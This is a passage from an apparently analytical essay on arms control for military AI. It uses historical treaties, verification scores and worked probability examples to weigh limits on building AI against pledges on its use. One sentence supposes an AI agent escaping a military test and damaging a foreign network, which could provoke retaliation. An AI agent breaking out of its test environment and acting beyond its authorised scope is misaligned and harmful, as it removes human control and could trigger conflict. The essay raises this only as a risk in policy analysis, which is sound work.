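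| No nuclear tests (Soviet Union) | Development | First test on 1 September 1961 | The Soviet announcement, then American sensors | Two days before the first test, and months or more before new warheads |
| No biological weapons (Soviet Union) | Development and capability | From 1975 | An accident in 1979, defectors from 1989 | None: certainty took about 14 years |

The longest delay in the table is for a limit on building, which suggests that such limits don't by their nature give early warning. The naval treaty and the biological one both restricted what states could build, and neither provided for inspectors. But a battleship was harder to hide because it sat in a dock for years, while a germ laboratory could pass for a drug company.

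Visibility therefore better explains how long a rival took to learn of a breach, but it does not fully explain how much warning the rival had. Gas attacks were highly visible, yet Ethiopia got no warning because the attack itself was the breach. A limit on building weapons makes warning possible, but whether a rival gets any depends on how visible the work is.

The table's seven rows are too few to prove this, and its best result partly reflects the rule about notice. But the traces that AI projects leave fit the same pattern. A new campus of data centres is hard to hide, as a battleship was, while a forbidden training run in a busy commercial data centre can be hidden among legitimate work, much as Biopreparat was hidden within a real industry.

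### Why states kept some promises

Scharre and Lamberth ask why some limits on weapons hold and others fail. They first consider what states want. A government weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and usually gives more weight to military value. They then consider whether restraint is practical.

| What helps a limit to hold | A case where it was present | A case where it was missing |
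|---|---|---|
| The weapon adds little | Gas, when both armies had masks | Submarines, which could cut off a country's supplies |
| The line is clear | "No gas" | Sinking merchant ships only after certain steps |
| Forces are able to comply | Leaders could keep gas in central stores | A submarine that surfaced might be sunk |
| Rivals can check | Battleships | Biological weapons |
| Few states have to agree | The naval treaty, with five members | Weapons that many countries can make |

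Lamberth and Scharre also stress reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". That is discouraging for a government that hopes to make a pledge alone and keep it whatever its rival does. But most pledges on AI would have to last through years of peace before any war, and Lamberth and Scharre think complicated limits work better in peacetime.

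A state's ability to keep its promise may matter especially for AI, because a state can break a promise by accident. In 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but it refrained from bombing British cities until August 1940, when some of its bombers got lost and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI agent that escaped from a military test and damaged a foreign network could set off similar retaliation.

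By these criteria, a promise not to use AI in war looks weak. AI has great military value and many countries can obtain it. Scharre and Lamberth also point out that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", and they expect narrower limits to work better. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would meet more of the criteria, since few states have nuclear weapons, but it would not meet the requirement that states can check compliance.

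A weapons ban that most states keep can still fail a state worried about one rival. The ban on biological weapons has been counted among the most successful ever because most states have kept it, but in the 1980s the one large violator was the Soviet Union, the state whose compliance mattered most to the United States.

### Scores for verification

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 in 2026 to try to measure how strictly each provides for checking. The score combines six things: the number of methods for checking, how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent the inspectors are, whether inspections happen automatically, whether states may use their own means such as satellites, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of methods and the depth of access count most.

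| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| INF (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the sea floor) | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention scores low because its members never agreed on an inspection system. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The low score fits how long it took to uncover the Soviet programme.

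The Seabed Treaty scores even lower, yet this seems to have mattered much less. During the negotiations, American officials argued that a nuclear base on the sea floor would be large, elaborate and hard to conceal. A treaty needs less formal checking when what it bans is easy to spot, so the scores are a better guide to how much access a treaty grants than to how soon anyone would notice a breach.

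A high score doesn't guarantee that violations will be detected either. The INF treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Later that decade, Russia began testing a missile the treaty banned, and the United States first accused it publicly in 2014.

Wan and colleagues found that treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Most of the highest-scoring agreements were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar arsenals and equal reason to demand inspections. The United States and China might be able to reach such an agreement on AI. A pledge by either country alone, without inviting inspectors, would score very low.

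### The breaches that nobody found

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the breaches that someone discovered. Suppose ten states secretly broke a promise, and their rivals caught four of them after an average of three years. Historians would know about those four breaches and how long they took to discover, but not that most of the cheating had succeeded.

Many violations may have gone undetected. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that almost 40% provided for no oversight at all. Some of the best evidence of violations came by luck. The West learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and might have learned less if the government had survived.

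The bias probably makes secret building look easier to detect than it is, because a laboratory that never leaks has no victims who could report it. Some attacks are missing too. Red Cross documents mention no gas attacks in Ethiopia after 5 May 1936, when Italian troops entered the capital, but *Force versus law* cites a count of about 100 tonnes of mustard gas bombs that Italy dropped afterwards.

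Lists of broken promises can also leave out cases where a warning worked, because a project that rivals stop early never becomes famous. Taiwan had promised not to build nuclear weapons but was secretly working towards them in the 1980s. One of the scientists in charge, Chang Hsien-yi, was passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988. Within weeks, American officials had made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium, and Taiwan never built a bomb.

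## What each kind of pledge costs, and how the two can be combined

Taiwan's secret nuclear programme ended because the United States had enough influence over Taiwan to get a reactor shut down. A rival that catches a state building forbidden AI will rarely have that much influence, so it may gain little from finding out early. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, that rivals can do something useful with the time they gain. Limits on building AI also burden a state more than use pledges do, so a government has to decide whether the extra information justifies the added burden.

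### After detection

In January 1961, when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what a country should do after it detects one. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), he answered that the prospect of discovery does not deter a government that plans to cheat if it thinks it can discourage, avoid or absorb the reaction.

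In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation into four groups: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps that restore the balance to what it would have been without the agreement, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would affect cautious cheaters more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect other policies. Restoring the balance also deters little, since a cheater gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé therefore thought the injured country had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

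A rival that discovers a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations has roughly four options:

| Response | How soon it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and impose sanctions | Months | Other states have to believe the evidence |
| Catch up with a similar training run | Less than four weeks at a data centre like Colossus 2, almost a year at one like Horinger | The rival needs the chips already |
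| Harden its defences | Weeks for the most important networks, years for the rest | Many owners are slow to install fixes |
| Sabotage or bomb the data centre | Hours or days | It could start a war, perhaps with an innocent state |

In the earlier timeline, the rival had 90 days of warning. That is plenty of time for a country with a data centre like Colossus 2 to catch up, but not for one whose largest data centre is like Horinger. Catching up only restores the balance, so by Iklé's reasoning the threat to do so would not deter much.

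Protests depend on evidence that other governments accept. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many friendly governments of its charge that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A photograph of a data centre that is plainly over a promised limit would be easier to share than an intercepted conversation about what a model is for. Even good evidence may not lead to action. The National Institute for Public Policy's (2021) checklist of responses to violations starts with inaction and accommodation.

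Hardening is the most attractive option when the evidence is uncertain, because better defences are useful even if the alarm was false. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start in fixing them. (Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the paper's section on the state of AI, which Dodge and Hochberg then edited.) A rival with a good model of its own could use 90 days of warning to find and fix flaws in much the same way.

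### When an alarm makes war more likely

Better monitoring can prevent a war or cause one, depending on how suspicious the rival already was. In the earlier example, the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, so it attacked whenever it put the chance of domination above 20%. Suppose again that its intelligence services detect 60% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of honest states, and that every cheating state would go on to dominate.

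If the rival's suspicion is 30%, as before, monitoring prevents a war whenever there is no alarm. But without monitoring, a rival whose suspicion is only 10% would not attack at all. With monitoring, an alarm raises that rival's suspicion to 57%, so it attacks the 105 states in every 1,000 that trigger an alarm, 45 of which are honest.

The trusting rival could wait for a second, independent alarm before attacking. It would then attack only about 2 of those honest states, but it would also fail to attack 24 of the 60 cheating states that set off the first alarm. Alternatively, it could build defences. If spending 5 on them reduced its loss from being dominated from 100 to 20, it would expect to lose about 16 in total after a single alarm, so it would prefer this to war.

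Strategists faced this problem with nuclear missiles. Missiles in hardened silos or submarines can survive an attack, so they do not have to be launched within minutes of a warning, according to a passage from a book on strategy reproduced on the blog Isegoria. A force that has to react within fifteen minutes faces "an awful choice" when its commanders think they have a warning but aren't sure. Similarly, a country that can run its power grid by hand and restore its computers from offline copies has time to check an alarm about AI before acting on it.

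A false alarm can lead to war, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had hidden such work well before, so the agencies were neither surprised nor reassured when they found no direct evidence of it. A state known to be good at hiding data centres could likewise find that keeping its pledge earns it no trust.

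### What a state gives up when it limits building

A pledge about using AI in war places no burden on a state in peacetime, but a limit on data centres also restricts hospitals, software companies and universities. A rival can check a 100-megawatt limit by satellite because the limit applies to every data centre, whatever its purpose. If the state exempted civilian data centres, the burden would be much smaller, but the rival would have to find out which ones were civilian.

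A country that is ahead in AI also risks losing its lead if it accepts limits. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international limits on AI because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also expect the limits to bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce them while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored them. They would rather the United States move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips.

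A state that pauses its AI research can lose a large lead. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then after a six-month pause in all its research, a rival that had kept working would need about 2.4 times less compute to build the same model. But Dodge and Hochberg's own history is partly about how states respond to violations rather than whether they detect them. They point out that between the world wars, other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it, a problem Iklé would have recognised. This history does not show that limits give no warning, and a state that makes a pledge alone can withdraw it if its rival races ahead.

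The third drawback is that proving compliance can expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

Some invented numbers show how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the deal is worth 30 to the state that might arm. A secret weapons project would cost it 5 and have a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection, and success would bring a gain of 100. Its expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 100 − 5, or 15. The state loses the 30 if monitoring catches the unfinished project, or if the project succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon. To deter the state, the total chance of losing the 30 has to be at least 50%, so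 monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of unfinished projects.

If better technology raises the chance of success to 30%, the monitoring has to catch 76%. If any access good enough to catch more than 60% would expose too many military secrets, the deal that was possible with the slower technology is impossible with the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring exposed no secrets, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state that might arm could allow more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Iraq refused to allow that much monitoring even when it had little to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

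The conflict is milder for some limits than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb material with a ban on making it into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants and a long time. Making the bombs is quick, can happen at many military bases, and can pass for tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors checking the second ban would need access to far more secrets. In AI, building data centres resembles producing bomb material, and adapting a model for attack resembles making the bomb.

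Even data centres contain valuable secrets. If training methods improve sixfold a year, an inspector who took home one year's improvements would save their country five-sixths of the compute needed to train a given model. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that developers take this risk seriously even with evaluators they have invited.

### Where AI falls among other technologies

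Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, rivals need more access to detect cheating. When the technology is everywhere, that access exposes more secrets. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 make 29 cases:

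| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Limits were fairly easy to agree. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology. States agreed almost no limits. |

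Rockets show how much the first question matters. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

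By contrast, the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same "dead zone", because its purpose is hidden in software and it will spread through the whole economy. They suggest that states might do better managing behaviour than limiting capabilities, even though a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

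This supports use pledges, but it is less relevant to limits on data centres. Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors and the means of production. A limit on all large data centres also removes the need to tell military from civilian uses, because it applies to both, but the state loses civilian benefits as a result.

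### When better checking makes things worse

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. More access would reassure the other side but might expose valuable information, and restricting access to protect that information would leave some doubt. Better AI analysis would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. Politicians who opposed the agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

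Suppose inspectors attach sensors that measure electric current to chips to tell training from inference. A few years later, better analysis of the same recordings might also reveal how a developer trains its models. The developer's government might then insist on less precise recordings, which would make hidden training harder to detect.

This cycle is a danger, but designers can weaken it. In one system described earlier, a computer that both sides have secured repeats some of the calculations and reports only whether they match. Even better analysis can extract very little from a yes-or-no answer. Both sides would still have to trust that computer, which is a hard problem.

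Daley also recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

His agreement would give warning without forbidding anything, so each side could keep developing AI. He thinks this could appeal to two governments that fear surprise. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to give warning.

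### Why a state might prefer to promise only restraint in use

The burdens described so far are a good reason to favour use pledges. A government can announce one in a day, without admitting inspectors, closing data centres or giving up civilian AI. It can also choose a line that everyone understands. Decades after his 1961 article, Iklé himself thought the tradition of not using nuclear weapons was sturdier than nuclear deterrence. In the passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age*, he wrote that "deterrence is theoretical; nonuse is concrete and unambiguous". It is beyond dispute that nobody has attacked with a nuclear weapon since 1945, though historians can argue about why.

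A use pledge is also safer if one side breaks it. If two states promise not to hold an AI cyber weapon and one cheats, only the cheater has the weapon. If they promise only not to use it, the victim can still respond in kind, as Britain and Germany both could with gas. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when the other side has a hundred.

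Use pledges also cause fewer false alarms, because a rival watching for an attack has no reason to panic about a new building. Once a state has a dangerous model, a promise about how it will use the model may be the only one it can credibly make, since nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

Finally, a public rule makes it easier for other states to condemn a breach. Without a rule, an attacker can say it did nothing unusual. This benefit is modest, since condemnation did little to stop Iraq's gas attacks, but a rule can also influence officials who would prefer not to break it.

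The lack of warning matters more when the victim might not survive the first breach. A country could probably recover from a short blackout and then retaliate, but it might not recover from an attack that disabled its nuclear forces. A use pledge is therefore reasonable for smaller harms but a poor choice for harms that would leave the victim unable to respond.

### Forbidding the test: the 2022 pledge on satellites

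A state can make a use pledge easier to check by also forbidding something that usually comes before the use. For example, on 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, a Russian missile had destroyed an old Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris.

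The pledge forbids destructive tests, which radars around the world can see. The United States can still own anti-satellite missiles and even fire them in a war. The superpowers' three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons had failed because nobody could say which spacecraft were weapons. A rule about destructive tests avoids that question.

Most other governments found the rule easy to support. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), which called on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions (SpaceNews, 2023). But China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. Apart from the United States, they are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, so their commitments mattered most.

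The United States also gave up little by making its promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) finds little military value in such tests. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it has not done so since. The promise has never become law, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out, so a president could end it with an announcement.

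The 2022 pledge also did not bar the United States from operating weapons in orbit, which it acknowledged doing in September 2026, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). A US military official confirmed in CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* that China, which had made no such pledge, has tested a weapon in space.

A test ban therefore gives rivals the most information about a newcomer, which would have to choose between testing visibly and relying on an unproven weapon. It gives them much less about a state that has already tested or can test without destroying anything.

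### Forbidding the stockpile: the 1969 pledge on germ weapons

President Nixon went much further on 25 November 1969, when he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its biological research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the pledge to toxins, the poisons that living things make. There was no treaty yet, and he asked for nothing in return.

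Parts of the US renunciation of biological weapons were visible. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and in 1971 Nixon announced that Fort Detrick, the centre of the weapons research, would become a cancer laboratory. To resume the programme, the government would have had to rebuild factories and stocks, which takes far longer than changing an order. The promise also helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

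Like the pledge on satellites, the American pledge on germ weapons required fairly little sacrifice. American officials doubted that the weapons were reliable, and the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

The United States did not fully keep its promise. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's order. Such a small amount could stay hidden for years even though the factories were closed publicly. A copy of a model's weights would be just as easy to hide.

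The promise did not reassure the Soviet Union either, which secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek later recalled that Soviet officials thought the Americans had just hidden their programme better. The United States had not invited them to check, and the exception for defensive research gave them a reason to doubt the promise.

### A combined pledge on power grids

A government could use the same approach for AI. Suppose it makes four promises about other countries' electricity supplies:

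| Promise | First act that would break it | What a rival might find |
|---|---|---|
| No AI attack on a foreign power grid | The attack | A blackout |
| No unit trained for such attacks | Assigning and training the staff | Orders, job records, a defector |
| No tests of the tools, and no entry into foreign grid networks | A rehearsal on a copy of a foreign grid, or a break-in | Unusual equipment purchases, or an intruder in its own network |
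| 180 days' public notice before any change | Breaking another promise without notice | The missing announcement |

The added promises can make a discovery stronger evidence of dishonesty. In an earlier example, discovering a military unit for AI cyber operations raised a rival's suspicion only from 30% to 34%, because most honest states would have such a unit too. But an honest state that had promised not to train a unit for attacks on power grids would very rarely have one. If a rival would find evidence of a power-grid attack unit in 50% of dishonest states and 5% of honest ones, finding that evidence would raise its suspicion from 30% to 81%.

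The combined pledge would also make it easier to judge break-ins. When American agencies found Volt Typhoon in energy companies' networks, they had to argue about what the hackers intended. Under the pledge, the break-in itself would be a violation, even if nobody caused a blackout. The victim would still have to show who was responsible, but it could search its own computers for evidence, without inspectors.

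The rival might also gain some time. In the earlier timeline, a state adapted a model and was ready to attack on day 5, while the rival became sure only on day 50. If the state also needed to train a unit and rehearse until day 100, the rival would have 50 days of warning instead of being 45 days late. This assumes the rival finds the preparations, and a small unit is easier to hide than a data centre.

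The notice period would not stop a government that already intended to cheat, but it would help restrain a later government that changed its mind and did not want to be caught breaking its word. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. If it had promised 180 days' notice, that announcement would at least have been a breach.

The pledge would not restrict civilian AI, but the military would have to stop exploring foreign power networks, which it may want to do for spying or to prepare for retaliation. The pledge would also need an exception for defence, since grid companies have to test their own systems. The government could publish the places and dates of these tests, so that an unannounced one would look suspicious.

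The state could also promise to announce every new data centre above 100 megawatts before construction starts. This would add little burden, since the state could still build as many as it liked. A rival that photographed an unannounced data centre would have evidence of a breach, and an announced one would be less likely to cause a false alarm.

A state could still cheat by skipping the unit and the rehearsal. It could have a general model study power-grid software as part of its defensive work, then order an attack that nobody had practised. Such an attack would be more likely to fail, which may deter a cautious government. This deterrent will weaken if models become good enough to succeed at the first attempt.
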